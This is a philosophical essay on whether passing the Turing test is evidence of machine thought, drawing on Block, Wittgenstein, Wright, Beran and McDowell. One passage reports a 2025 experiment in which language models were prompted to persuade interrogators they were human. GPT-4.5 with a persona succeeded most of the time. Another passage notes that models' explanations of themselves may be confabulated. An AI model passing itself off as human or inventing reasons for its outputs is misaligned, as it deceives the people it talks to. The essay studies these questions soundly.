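Shieber tries to answer Block's objection that a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a stored table. He accepts that such a machine is conceivable. But he argues that if we accept statistical rather than logical proof, and make very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing the test shows that the machine does not work that way. He claims only to have answered Block, and says that another argument against the test might still succeed.

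### What the experiments measure

The experimental record on how often non-thinkers pass begins with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It matched patterns in what the user typed and returned stock phrases, often turning the user's words into a question. Some people responded to it as though it were a psychotherapist. Rapaport describes a conversation in which the user pretended to be Hamlet. Near the end, the program repeated one of its earlier comments, and the accidental juxtaposition led the user to remark that he had never thought of that. Rapaport notes that we learn more about the user from this than about ELIZA.

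Oppy and Dowe reply that people charmed by a program in ordinary use are not conducting Turing's test, in which the interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine. They also give little weight to the early competitions. A program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, Cleverbot did even better in a 2011 demonstration, and Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in 2014, and some people then announced that it had passed the Turing test. All three trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

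Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a larger trial, closer to Turing's design, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran the experiment on two separate groups, undergraduates and people recruited through the online service Prolific. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the human. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine about half the time.

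The machines were ELIZA, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa two kinds of instructions. In the short version, they told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In the longer version, the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

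| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people. The result for LLaMa with the same prompt did not differ significantly from chance. Jones and Bergen's baselines, ELIZA and GPT-4o, did significantly worse than chance.

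ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, helps show how often machines that do not think pass the test, because hardly anyone believes that it thinks. If winning a single game counts as passing, ELIZA passed in 23 per cent of its games. Using that figure instead of the invented pass rate for non-thinkers in the first example, with the other figures unchanged, lowers the probability that a winning machine thinks to about 3.4 per cent. If passing means doing as well as a human being over the whole series of games, ELIZA clearly fails. This supports Oppy and Dowe's view that a single game is very weak evidence of thought and a long series is much stronger evidence.

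GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate is much harder to use in assigning the probabilities, because we would first have to know whether GPT-4.5 thinks, and the experiment doesn't settle that. If it doesn't think, the figure is how often one non-thinker wins, which is a very bad result for the test. If it does, the figure is how often a thinker wins.

The same model did twice as well when Jones and Bergen gave it a persona prompt telling it what sort of person to sound like, and it is hard to believe that the prompt made it a thinker. An actor also does better with a well-written part, and it takes some ability to follow such instructions well, but the improvement is then evidence of an ability to play a part. The human players, who certainly think, lost to GPT-4.5 in nearly three games out of four, so the interrogators must have been going by something other than whether a player could think. They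 had to name one player as the human, and nobody asked them whether either player was thinking.

Rapaport cites this experiment when he writes that, in one sense, the Turing test has been passed. But he thinks it is better to ask whether any system has consistently passed numerous tests with numerous judges. Asking whether language models have passed *the* Turing test is a mistake, in his view, because there are only various tests with various rules. He distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have a friendly conversation and see no reason to doubt what they are talking to, from "incredulous" ones, who know the field and probe for weaknesses. He says the general public has accepted language models as intelligent, but incredulous judges on the whole have not. Jones and Bergen met the demand for many runs, but their participants were undergraduates and paid volunteers who talked for five minutes,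 whereas Oppy and Dowe describe long sessions with skilled participants.

Rapaport also compares the judges to those of a television cooking competition, who decide by their own tastes because there is no independent standard of cooking. In his view there is none of intelligence either, apart from a vague comparison with human beings. He concludes that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a machine to have it. This conclusion is incompatible with the symptom reading, which treats behaviour as evidence that a machine really is intelligent. But if Rapaport is right that there is no independent standard, the symptom reading has a problem that better experiments would not solve.

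### The missing second check

Beran (2014), in *Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test*, compares the Turing test to a medical one. Suppose that doctors have a test for a disease that causes no visible symptoms in its early stages. The test is useful only if doctors can carry it out in practice and it sorts patients into two groups in an informative way. There must also be an independent way to check whether the result was right. Another test might provide this, and if not, symptoms will eventually appear in those who have the disease. Doctors can then learn how often the test gives a false alarm by counting the patients who tested positive and never fell ill.

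The Turing test is used to detect thought in a machine as a blood test is used to detect an illness, but there is no separate way to find out whether the machine thinks. A judge who doubts the result can question the machine for longer, or ask a colleague to question it, but will only get more of the same kind of evidence. Beran objects that the test's predictions cannot be checked, not merely that it makes mistakes. Doctors have gradually improved many poor diagnostic tests, but only because they could eventually tell who had been ill.

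Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. To learn from experience that one thing is a symptom of another, people must have found the two together.
2. To have found them together, they must sometimes have been able to tell that the second was present without relying on the first.
3. Apart from one's own case, we can tell whether something thinks only from what it says and does.
4. One's own case is a single case, and it isn't a machine.
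5. So nobody has learnt from experience that conversation is a symptom of thought in machines, and nobody can say how often machines that don't think will pass.

Wright's regress argument, which concludes that grounds cannot all be symptoms, generalises the second step. He has a related argument against those who hold that what makes a statement true can be something we could never recognise. They need to explain how experience could teach us that something within it is a reliable sign of something beyond it. He mentions the old belief that early holly berries are a sign of a hard winter, which was discredited because people can tell whether a winter is hard without looking at the holly. If nobody could ever tell that a machine was thinking except by its performance, experience could neither confirm nor discredit the performance as a sign of thought.

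The third step is open to question. People know a great deal about one another besides what they say in conversation. They see each other repair engines, look after children, change their minds and act on what they have decided. If some of this counts as a ground for saying that people think, whether as a criterion or a symptom, we could use it to check whether people who converse intelligently also think. We could then say that experience has shown this to be so among human beings. Conversation would be a symptom of thought, and the regress would end with the wider facts about how people live.

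This is probably the best way to defend the correlation, but it gives us little evidence about machines, because everyone in the sample is human. A barometer marked "fair" and "stormy" at sea level will point to "stormy" on a mountain even in perfect weather, because air pressure falls with altitude. Its marks are reliable only near the height where they were checked. Similarly, people who converse well without thinking are so rare that we can't learn from experience with people how common such machines will be.

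### Thought as a theoretical posit

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor gave a different reply in *Operationalism and Ordinary Language* (1965), a critique of Wittgenstein. They rejected the assumption that if behaviour is not a criterion of a mental state, people must have learnt to connect the two by observing them together. Their counterexample was the cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. Physicists treat the trail as excellent evidence that a particle has passed, but nobody established this by observing particles in some other way and noting that trails went with them. The trail is not part of the meaning of "charged particle" either, since someone could understand the term without having heard of cloud chambers. Physicists trust the trails because of a theory in which a passing particle ionises the gas and vapour condenses on the ions,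 and this theory also explains many other things.

On their view, we are in a similar position with other people's minds. A child learns words such as "believe", "want" and "intend" together, as parts of a system that links mental states to one another and to conduct. People use this system to explain what others do, and the success of these explanations gives them reason to believe the states exist. This generalizes Moor's remark that another person's ability to think is part of a theory he has about that person's actions.

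The reply defeats the objection as set out above, because the objection's first step is false: experience can support a connection between two things without anyone having observed both. It is less clear that the reply answers Wright. A theory can have observable consequences only if some connections between its terms and what we observe are in place from the start, and people learning mental vocabulary accept these connections before they have tested any of them. Chihara and Fodor can answer that the connections are provisional, and that people could give them up if the theory as a whole did badly. But this answer brings them very close to the weak notion of a criterion that Wright was prepared to keep, on which some grounds need no prior support from experience, though experience can still discredit them.

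Chihara and Fodor were writing about human beings, but their cloud chamber example is a good guide to how one would have to test for thought in machines. Physicists don't accept every streak in the chamber as the track of a particle. They apply a magnetic field, which bends the track of a charged particle but not a scratch on the glass. The hypothesis that there is a particle gains support when it correctly predicts cases that nobody had examined when it was formed.

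Something similar is possible with a conversing machine. Rapaport reports that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in translating a passage about the mathematician Vera T. Sós. It answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow could know that this was an explanation and not just more statistical parroting. One could test this by putting a man's name in the original and changing nothing else. If the pronouns changed, the name was affecting the translation as ChatGPT had said, and if they did not, ChatGPT had made up the explanation afterwards.

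Such an experiment provides real evidence because it tests more than how convincing the answer sounds, but it is not decisive in either direction. A simple program with a list of women's names would also change its pronouns. And a made-up explanation would not show that the machine doesn't think, since people make them up too. Rapaport mentions patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres who give confident but false reasons for their own odd behaviour. He also cites evidence that language models' explanations of themselves are not trustworthy. Only many such results, on many subjects, would show whether a machine's beliefs and reasons explain its behaviour better than something else does.

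The machine that has answered experts' questions for months does well by this standard as long as nobody knows how it works. The experts have in effect been predicting its behaviour. They expect, for instance, that if it has understood an objection, it will see what the objection implies for a different case. Most of these predictions have come true, and the only developed theory the experts have for such conduct is the one they apply to each other. Moor accepted that such a verdict is open to revision, for example if a hidden human operator were discovered.

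An account of the mechanism may provide a rival explanation of a pass, and the argument then depends again on how often non-thinkers pass. On the explanatory version of the symptom reading, we estimate this from how well a mechanism without thought could be expected to do under that sort of questioning, and need not count machines that passed without thinking. This is easy for ELIZA, since anyone who knows how it works can predict that it will soon break down. For a system trained on human writing, two people could agree about the engineering and every line of the transcript, yet one could put the chance of passing without thought at one in a thousand and the other at one in two. They would disagree about whether what such a system does when it answers a new question already counts as thinking, and further passes would not help them settle that.

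## Behaviour as a criterion that can be defeated

On the symptom reading, a judge needs some idea of how often machines converse well without thinking before he can say how strongly a machine's conversation supports the claim that it thinks. Those who treat conversation as a defeasible criterion hold instead that good conversation supports this claim because of what "think" means, and does so until something defeats that support.

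The model for this kind of support is English contract law, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described it in 1949. If one party makes an offer, the other accepts it, and each gives or promises something in return, there is a contract, unless the defendant can show fraud, duress, lunacy or another recognised defence. Lawyers sometimes sum up these defences by saying that consent must be "true, full and free". Hart found this misleading because it suggests that the claimant must establish a further fact, when it means only that none of the defences applies, which the claimant does not have to prove.

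Baker, who contributed to a 1977 volume of essays in Hart's honour, gave support of this kind a central place in his theory of meaning. He held that criterial support, unlike entailment, can lapse when we learn more. A wince supports "he is in pain", but not once we learn that he is rehearsing a play. Inductive evidence can also lapse, but on Baker's account it is a necessary truth, not an empirical discovery, that winces count in favour of pain.

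### Wright's schema

Wright tried to state the relation exactly in his 1978 lecture. Let P be the statement that a criterion supports, for example "Jones has toothache", and let D<sub>1</sub> to D<sub>n</sub> be statements that someone can check, such as descriptions of how Jones looks and behaves. Wright's Criterial Schema is then:

If someone

- has verified each of D<sub>1</sub> to D<sub>n</sub>,
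- has no reason to doubt P, and
- has no information that would explain why D<sub>1</sub> to D<sub>n</sub> are true without supposing P,

then it is reasonable for him to believe P.

Descriptions are a criterion for P if putting them into the schema gives a result that is true and could not have been false. They are a symptom if the result is true but might have been false, and they have no bearing on P if it is false. Wright imagines Jones sitting miserably in a dentist's waiting room, about to have treatment for what he says is a badly infected molar. Those who believe in criteria would count a full description of his behaviour as a criterion for his being in pain. The neighbour's car in the drive is a symptom of her being at home, since it makes that belief reasonable only because of her habits.

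The schema also requires that one be able to understand each description without already understanding P, a restriction that matters more for machines than for Jones. Wright included it so that the descriptions could not make the belief reasonable without the other two conditions. If "Jones is wincing from his toothache" were among the descriptions, it would make the belief reasonable by itself.

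### Oppy and Dowe's version

Oppy and Dowe, by contrast, explain a criterion in terms of entailment. On their account, passing the test entails that a machine thinks, but only together with other truths about the machine. If passing alone entailed thought, this would be behaviourism.

The laws of physics might provide such help. Oppy and Dowe quote the physicist Frank Tipler on whether a human being could run a test-passing program by hand, looking up each step in books. Tipler estimates that the person would have to take down more than 100 million books, glance through them and put them back within 100 seconds. Moving them would use about as much power as 300 million large nuclear power plants produce. So if these are the laws of nature, nobody is producing a passing machine's replies in that way, though other kinds of faking remain possible.

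The additional truths must be restricted, however. If "this machine has a mind" is true and can be one of them, it entails by itself that the machine has a mind, so any fact about the machine's behaviour would count as a criterion. Oppy and Dowe call this the threat of trivialization. They avoid it by requiring that the additional truths contain no mental vocabulary, which they note is only one way to do so.

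The requirement may not be enough. Suppose that a true description of the machine's workings, in purely physical terms, entails that it thinks. Suppose also that the machine's fan hums. Then either the fan is silent or the machine works as described. Since the fan hums, it follows that the machine works as described and therefore thinks. The definition was meant to pick out behaviour like conversation, but it would make the humming a criterion of thought.

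There is also a difficulty in the other direction. The truths that would help most to complete the entailment are that nobody is feeding the machine its answers to deceive the judges, that it isn't a hoax, and so on. These are about people's intentions, so the ban on mental vocabulary excludes them. If no set of non-mental truths entails that something thinks, then nothing is a criterion of thought in this sense. Baker and the early Wright avoid both difficulties because they claim only that the grounds make a belief reasonable, not that they entail it. Like Hart's contract lawyers, they leave the list of exceptions open, so nobody can say in advance everything that would overturn the belief.

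### The argument for the machine

With the notion in this form, we can return to the machine that has held its own through months of expert questioning. The argument that it thinks has four premises:

1. Sustained, sensible conversation is a criterion of thought in human speakers.
2. Criteria concern what a speaker says and does, not what the speaker is made of.
3. The machine satisfies this criterion.
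4. We know of nothing that defeats it.
5. So we are entitled to say that the machine thinks.

The conclusion is about what we may reasonably say. If engineers later find a hidden typist, their discovery will show that the machine was not thinking, but not that we were unreasonable to say it was. Whether such an entitlement could ever amount to knowledge is a separate question.

### One criterion among several

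The claim about human speakers seems hard to deny. Suppose a woman spends an hour on a train arguing with a stranger about a court case. He answers her points and drops one of his own when he sees where it leads. If a friend who suspects no trick later asks her what reason she has to believe that the stranger thinks, it is hard to know what sort of reason would satisfy the friend. Beran concludes from the oddity of such questions that thinking has no criteria at all, a view too radical to fit the premise.

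Beran also has an objection that accepts that there are criteria. He says we usually apply a word on the basis of a set of criteria, not a single exclusive one. Those who treat success in the Turing test as *the* criterion of machine thought are proposing a single criterion that applies to exactly the things the word applies to. Beran doubts that there could be such a criterion for anything other than itself, because either it would not be unique or nothing would distinguish it from the thing it is supposed to indicate.

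His example is a doctorate. It makes no sense to ask whether someone who has passed the examinations and defended a thesis is really a doctor, because the title only records that she has done these things. If passing the test were related to thinking in the same way, "thinking machine" would be a title for machines that pass, and nobody could sensibly deny it to one that did. But people do deny it, and they don't seem to be making the same mistake as someone who accepts that a person has earned a doctorate but denies that she is a doctor.

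This is a good objection to some of Turing's followers, but the premise doesn't depend on what they said, since it makes conversation a criterion without ruling out others. Turing himself claimed only that he knew of no better criterion. Beran describes this as a provisional claim that later writers hardened. A defeasible criterion, unlike the one for having a doctorate, can also be met where the thing is absent. We can therefore sensibly ask whether a machine that has passed really thinks, and some facts would count for or against it.

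The objection still has some force, because the machine does nothing but converse. The stranger on the train also finds his seat, looks after his luggage and gets off at the right station, and if he did none of these things competently, the woman might begin to wonder about him. The machine has no other conduct that could confirm what its conversation suggests. So conversation, which is one criterion among several for people, may be the only one available for the machine.

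Turing would answer that conversation gives access to many criteria. He thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. An examiner can ask for a chess move, a proof, a summary of yesterday's discussion or a better version of a bad paragraph, and in each case the machine does the task as well as talking about it. The machine can also say it will avoid a certain word for the rest of the afternoon, and the examiner can see whether it does. This goes a long way towards answering the objection, but the examiner can't see whether the machine would act on its words outside the conversation, because it has no opportunity to.

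### Jefferson's sonnet

Turing defended the premise that criteria concern what a speaker says and does against Jefferson. In 1949 Jefferson had demanded a sonnet that came from real feeling and said that merely signalling feelings artificially would be "an easy contrivance". Besides the demand for certainty, Oppy and Dowe find in Jefferson's words the ideas that a mind must know what it has done and that an intellect can't exist apart from desires and emotions.

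Turing dealt mainly with the demand for certainty, and answered it by pointing to the polite convention that everyone thinks. He then described an oral examination in which the examiner questions the machine about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

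Turing doubted that Jefferson would call this an easy contrivance and took the phrase to mean devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on from time to time. The example is effective because the examiner relies on the right evidence. He notices that the machine has seen why an alternative fails and can say why his counterexample doesn't count. He would judge a student by the same evidence, regardless of what the student was made of.

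Examiners already know what students are made of, so the fact that they don't ask doesn't show that it is irrelevant. Similarly, they judge students by their answers and don't usually check for an earpiece, but an earpiece would still make a difference. We may leave something unchecked because we think it is irrelevant or because we take it for granted.

The word "polite" does not support the criterial reading either, because people can be polite without believing what they say. A guest may politely praise soup he dislikes, and a guest who keeps silent has not misunderstood the word "good". If we say only out of courtesy that other people think, then extending the courtesy to machines would not show that they think. The criterial reading requires a convention about what "think" means, so that someone who refuses to follow it without a special reason is using the word wrongly. Turing may have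 meant nothing so definite. His remark sounds like a joke about solipsists, and his argument against Jefferson needs only the claim that our reasons for saying that machines think could be as good as our reasons for saying that other people do.

The premise is more secure in a weaker form, on which what a speaker is made of is no part of the ground for saying that it thinks, though facts about its material might still defeat that ground or affect whether it applies. Beran gives this some support, despite his objections to the test. In his view, human beings are distinctive as thinkers because they take part in a practice of giving reasons, asking for them and accepting correction, not because of some inner mechanism. If so, a machine's materials matter only to the extent that they affect whether it can take part in that practice.

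### Having learnt algebra

It is less clear that the machine satisfies the criterion. One problem is how to describe what it has done. The experts would say that it followed an objection, took back a mistake and made a joke. But only something that thinks can follow an objection, so anyone who counts this as a ground has already assumed that the machine thinks, which breaks Wright's restriction. A list of only which characters appeared on the screen and when would satisfy the restriction, but nobody learns the word "think" in connection with characters on a screen, and it is hard to believe that such a list is a criterion of anything.

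Some descriptions of behaviour fall in between. We can check that a chess move gives mate, that a sum is right, or that a reply identifies the step where a proof fails, without first settling whether whoever produced it thinks. According to Beran, we say that parrots can speak but not that they can tell stories, because there is no point in asking a parrot to summarise the plot, continue from where it stopped or retell one part in more detail. We can ask the machine to do all these things and judge the results by comparing them with the story. We can therefore state much of the criterion without begging the question.

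The other problem is that an utterance counts as a criterion only in suitable circumstances. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that A writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B looks for the rule. The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 occurs to B, and he says that he can go on. In remark 154, Wittgenstein writes that if anything has to lie behind B's uttering the formula, it is particular circumstances and not an accompanying mental process. These circumstances justify B in saying that he can go on. They include, according to remark 179, that he has learnt algebra and has used such formulas before. Wittgenstein makes a similar point in remark 164, where he says that we apply different criteria for a person's reading in different circumstances.

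Suppose a small boy who knows no algebra says "*n* squared plus *n* minus one" because he has just heard his sister say it. His saying it is no reason to think that he can continue the series. We might explain this by saying that giving the formula is a criterion of understanding, which the boy's ignorance defeats. Or we might say that it is a criterion only for people who have learnt algebra, so in his case there was nothing to defeat.

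The choice of explanation doesn't matter for the boy, but it does for the machine, because each explanation gives the judge a different task. If a lack of suitable training is a defeater, a judge who knows nothing about the machine's past may take its replies at face value. If suitable training is one of the circumstances that make the replies a criterion, he needs some reason to believe that the machine has had it. He has such a reason when he judges an adult stranger, since nearly everyone has been to school and has talked to other people since infancy. He has none when he judges a machine whose workings and history are unknown, so the premise is unsupported.

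Wittgenstein's wording fits the second explanation better, since he treats the circumstances as justifying B rather than treating their absence as counting against B. But he also says that B's words are not short for a description of all these circumstances. B need not have them in mind, and presumably the rest of us need not check them.

The best reply to the problem is that performance can largely make up for a missing background. If we doubt that B understands, we can ask him to continue, and if he writes 41, 55, 71 and then continues several new series, we will stop caring about his schooling. In remark 179 Wittgenstein says that even if B thinks of no formula and simply goes on correctly, we would in certain circumstances say that he too knew how to go on. In remark 157 he imagines people training human beings or other creatures to serve as reading machines. He says that the change when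 a pupil begins to read is a change in behaviour, and that "reading" here is independent of any mental or other mechanism. Earlier training matters a great deal when we have only a single remark to judge by, but less when we can keep asking questions. An unknown machine may therefore satisfy no criterion in five minutes but satisfy one over months.

Some circumstances can't be made up for in this way. Beran reports Carlo Penco's argument that the interrogator should use remarks that depend on the situation, such as "This is a nice colour" or "This man is someone familiar to you, isn't he?" Speakers who share their surroundings handle such remarks easily. A machine that receives only typed words shares nothing with the experts except their conversation, though after some months that gives them a fair amount to refer back to. Beran also reports Stuart Shanker's argument that a speaker follows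 rules only if it can break them, correct itself and appeal to the rule to explain what it did, and that causal workings do not amount to this. Beran doesn't think this defeats the test, since the judges can expect such conduct from whatever they question. The machine has taken back its mistakes when the experts pointed them out. Anyone who objects that it only seemed to be correcting itself needs to say what more they would ask of a student.

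The premise that the machine satisfies the criterion is therefore defensible only if its performance is long and varied, and only if the way it learnt to talk is not an essential part of the circumstances. Anyone who thinks that a speaker must have learnt to talk among other people, by being corrected, encouraged and misunderstood, will not accept the premise on the basis of a transcript.

### Nothing known against it

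The last premise, that we know of nothing that defeats the criterion, is true of the machine by stipulation, since nobody knows yet how it works. This may make the entitlement too easy to obtain. An examiner who hears whispering and deliberately does not turn round knows of no cheating, but nobody would say he was entitled to pass the candidate. The premise must therefore also rule out anything defeating the criterion that the judges would have noticed if they had taken reasonable care.

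Wright later worries that defeasible grounds might mislead us too often to deserve our trust, and this worry also applies to his own schema. He asks us to imagine that a great many people have been faking toothache. Nothing suggests that Jones is one of them, and we have no rival explanation of his behaviour. Both conditions in the schema still hold, but we would hesitate to draw a firm conclusion about Jones. The schema seems to be true only because faking happens not to be so common.

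To deal with this, Wright considers also requiring that the believer have no reason to expect that he will later have to withdraw P, and no reason even to keep an open mind about it. But this may be too strong, for a reason that resembles the threat of trivialization. Someone who meets this condition presumably has reason to believe that he will never have to withdraw P. If he also expects to go on learning, he has reason to believe that everything he learns will leave P well supported. It is then already reasonable for him to believe P, whatever Jones is doing in the waiting room, so the new condition makes the rest of the schema, including the behaviour, unnecessary. Wright leaves open whether this is only a fault in the formulation.

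Conversing machines are in some ways like Jones's malingering neighbours. Surgeons and anatomists have looked inside human heads for centuries without finding anything that led people to stop saying that human beings think. But people who learn how ELIZA works generally conclude that it understood nothing, and they conclude the same about the chatbots that did well in the early competitions. So a judge who learns only that a machine has charmed somebody in a short conversation has a reason to keep an open mind about whether it thinks, even if he has no evidence against this machine in particular.

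This doesn't carry over directly to the machine in the example. Experts would have found out ELIZA and its successors within a morning, and there is no similar record of machines that survived months of expert scrutiny and then turned out, for reasons everyone accepted, not to think. But there is also no good record of such machines turning out to think, and engineers can examine their workings. We therefore seem entitled to ascribe thought to the machine, though this entitlement is more open to defeat than our entitlement to ascribe thought to the stranger on the train. It would be a mistake to demand that a judge rule out all future surprises first, because by that standard he couldn't say that Jones has toothache.

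### Building to a criterion

Beran also objects to how a machine may come to satisfy the criterion. He distinguishes looking for a criterion from setting out to bring it about. His example is from Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim*, where someone reasons that because great artists have a lot of women, a man who can get a lot of women must be a great artist. Beran thinks programmers risk the same mistake when they work on making a machine pass the test instead of making it think. They will give it a narrow skill, like that of someone who relies on a few mannerisms to pass himself off as somebody else for half an hour.

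The joke in *Lucky Jim* works because having many women is at best a symptom of being a great artist. By contrast, it often makes sense to bring about a criterion. A teacher who wants a child to be able to add teaches the child to give right answers to all kinds of sums, and once the child does so reliably, the teacher has nothing further to produce. Nobody complains that the teacher aimed at the criterion of adding instead of at adding. Similarly, a cook who sets out to serve good meals, and does so for years, has become a good cook.

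Behaviour can mislead when there is a short cut to producing it. A child who has memorised the answers to the twenty sums on a test gets them right without having learnt to add. Wright's condition about rival explanations gives a way to tell him apart from a child who can add. Memorisation explains his answers to those twenty sums, but it wouldn't explain a right answer to a sum he had never seen. Similarly, it isn't enough to object that someone built a machine to pass the test. One has to say what the builders did, and whether that would explain the machine's actual replies if it did not think.

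Beran recommends that the test should not let contestants prepare for known conditions, which fits the reply well. Preparation for a fixed test explains success in that test, but it explains less the more freely the experts can choose their questions. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer open questioning to a set format, and does not show that a machine built to converse can't satisfy a criterion of thought.

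The reply is weaker if the preparation was as wide as the questioning. The machine's makers might have trained it on a vast amount of human writing, covering every subject the experts could raise. They could not have foreseen the experts' questions, so this training is unlike memorising twenty sums. But they did aim for replies like those people give, and judges can disagree about whether this explains the replies without supposing thought, just as they do on the symptom reading. Wright's schema can't answer that question, because its condition about rival explanations presupposes an answer.

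## Whether a defeasible criterion can give knowledge that a machine thinks

If good conversation is a defeasible criterion of thought, the experts who have questioned the machine for months are entitled to say that it thinks. The philosophers who developed the notion of a criterion also wanted it to give knowledge that is secure against scepticism. McDowell argued in his British Academy lecture *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982) that a defeasible criterion never gives knowledge of another mind.

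He argues that if criteria are defeasible, a man on stage can meet the criteria for pain without being in pain. So an observer who has found out only that a man meets the criteria has found out something that would also be true if the man were acting. For all the observer knows, the man is not in pain, so the observer can't know that he is. *McDowell and scepticism about other minds*, a set of teaching notes, explains the point in terms of luck. The observer experiences only the behaviour, not whether anything defeats the criterion this time. If his belief is true, he has therefore been lucky, and a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

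Defenders of criteria could answer that the connection between the behaviour and pain is a convention, and that a sceptic who accepts that the behaviour occurs but doubts the pain is merely "objecting to a convention". McDowell thinks the observer still wouldn't know that the person is in pain. Suppose a club has a rule that the doorman should treat anyone in the club tie as a member. A doorman who turned away a man in the tie would not have understood his job. But because members lend their ties, following the rule doesn't give the doorman knowledge that the man is a member.

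### Two observers

McDowell supports the point with a pair of cases. In each, an observer watches someone who meets the criteria for some inner state. The two observers have the same experience, but only one of the people observed is in that state. The observer who is right is supposed to know it, yet neither observer can detect the only difference between the cases. McDowell asks how that difference could give one of them knowledge. It seems more natural to say that it leaves both of them ignorant.

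Suppose that panels of experts in Leeds and Lyon question two machines for months and their transcripts match word for word, although the machine in Leeds thinks and the one in Lyon doesn't. Anyone who takes conversation to be a defeasible criterion has to allow that this could happen, though a behaviourist would deny it. Both panels have the same ground, neither has a special reason for doubt, and each is entitled to say that its machine thinks. If the Leeds panel also knows that its machine thinks, something must put it in a better position than the Lyon panel, but on the defeasible reading its ground is no better.

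### Criteria that someone only seems to meet

McDowell thought that we can know what other people think or feel, and that his opponents had misdescribed deception. They assume that a successful pretender meets the criteria for pain and that his pretending then defeats them. In McDowell's view, the pretender only appears to meet them. Anyone who does meet the criteria is in pain, and an observer who recognises this has a ground that he couldn't have had if the person were pretending.

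To hold this, McDowell has to reject what he calls the "highest common factor" conception of experience. *True, but Inexpressible?* outlines Duncan Pritchard's reconstruction of the argument for this conception, and takes that argument to be behind some of the criticism of McDowell. According to the argument, a person in a deceptive case has only the way things appear to him as a reason for his belief. He cannot tell a deceptive case from a good one, so in the good case too his only reason is the way things appear. McDowell accepts that the person cannot tell the cases apart but denies that the conclusion follows. Champagne (2015), in *Disjunctivism and the Ethics of Disbelief*, quotes him as saying that his own conception "blocks the inference". He calls it disjunctive because an experience is either one in which a fact shows itself or one in which it merely seems to, and on his view the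 two cases share no experience that is all the observer has to go on.

A genuine ten-pound note is worth more than a perfect forgery, even if its owner can't tell the two apart. So things we can't tell apart can still differ in worth. This is harder to accept about reasons than about money. A genuine note benefits its owner whether or not he can recognise it, but people usually expect a reason to be something they can recognise and offer to others.

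McDowell's own example is a simple drawing of a face. The curve of the mouth may be what makes it right to call the face cheerful, yet another drawing may contain an exact copy of that curve even though its face isn't cheerful. The curve makes the first face cheerful but not the second. Nobody would explain this by saying that the curve gives defeasible support to the claim that each face is cheerful and that something in the second drawing defeats it, and no such explanation is needed.

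The drawing does show that a piece of behaviour may be a ground in one setting and not in another without anything having been defeated. This fits the boy who repeats his sister's formula without knowing any algebra. But it is less useful for the two panels. Anyone who wonders whether the second face is cheerful can look at the eyes, which are also on the paper. The panels have already looked at everything in the transcripts, and whatever distinguishes the machine in Leeds from the one in Lyon is not there. So the drawing explains how the same words could express thought in one machine and not in the other, but not how anyone reading them could tell.

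McDowell would probably say that this demand relies on the idea that we must have a firmer grip on the basis for a judgement than on the judgement itself. He grants that it is natural to think this, but he thinks it an illusion that we have to. On his view, our knowledge that a man is showing pain is no firmer than our knowledge that he is in pain, and we don't establish the first and then infer the second. This is an attractive account of what happens when a friend burns her hand on the stove, but it fits a test awkwardly, since people use a test because its result is easier to establish than what they want to find out.

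### What the knowledge would consist in

Wright's 1984 paper develops McDowell's objection into a dilemma for those who wanted criteria to refute the sceptic. They can concede that an observer who recognises that someone meets the criteria for pain does not thereby know that he is in pain. They can still say that the observer is entitled to *claim* to know this, and must withdraw the claim if contrary evidence turns up later. Wright asks what would make such a claim true. If meeting the criteria justifies the claim to know but does not amount to knowledge, then something else must amount to knowledge.

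If this something else is within the observer's reach when he makes his claim, he could find it by looking further, and it is unclear why a convention should let him stop at the criteria. It is also unclear how it could be within reach, because information that defeats the criteria might emerge at any time after the behaviour. If it is out of reach, things look the same to the observer whether he knows or not, and the sceptic will ask why it is reasonable to treat the behaviour as a sign of thought. The experts face the same problem. If further questions could reveal what makes it true that they know the machine thinks, they should ask them. If no questions could reveal it, they have done all they can and still cannot say whether they know.

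Wright considers two ways out. One is to change what a claim to know means, so that an expert who says "I know that it thinks" means only that his present information includes a satisfied criterion and nothing that defeats it. If he says this on Monday and someone discovers a hidden typist on Friday, he will no longer say it, but what he said on Monday will still have been true, just as "it is raining" may be true on Monday and false on Friday. But he could then say that he used to know that the machine thinks but has since learnt too much. Wright finds this paradoxical, because on the ordinary conception a rational being who forgot nothing could never lose any knowledge.

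Not everyone agrees with him about the ordinary conception. Suppose the machine in Leeds does think and the panel knows it, but a normally honest technician then falsely tells the panel that he typed the replies himself. It seems that the experts no longer know the machine thinks, although they have forgotten nothing. Moeller (2014), in *Defeasible Knowledge*, works out consequences of the view that knowledge can be defeated, and argues that this view is in tension with the principle that people can know whatever they know to follow from what they know. But even if knowledge can be defeated, that doesn't rescue the proposal Wright was attacking. The panel in this story loses knowledge of something true, whereas on the proposal the experts with the hidden typist would have "known" something false.

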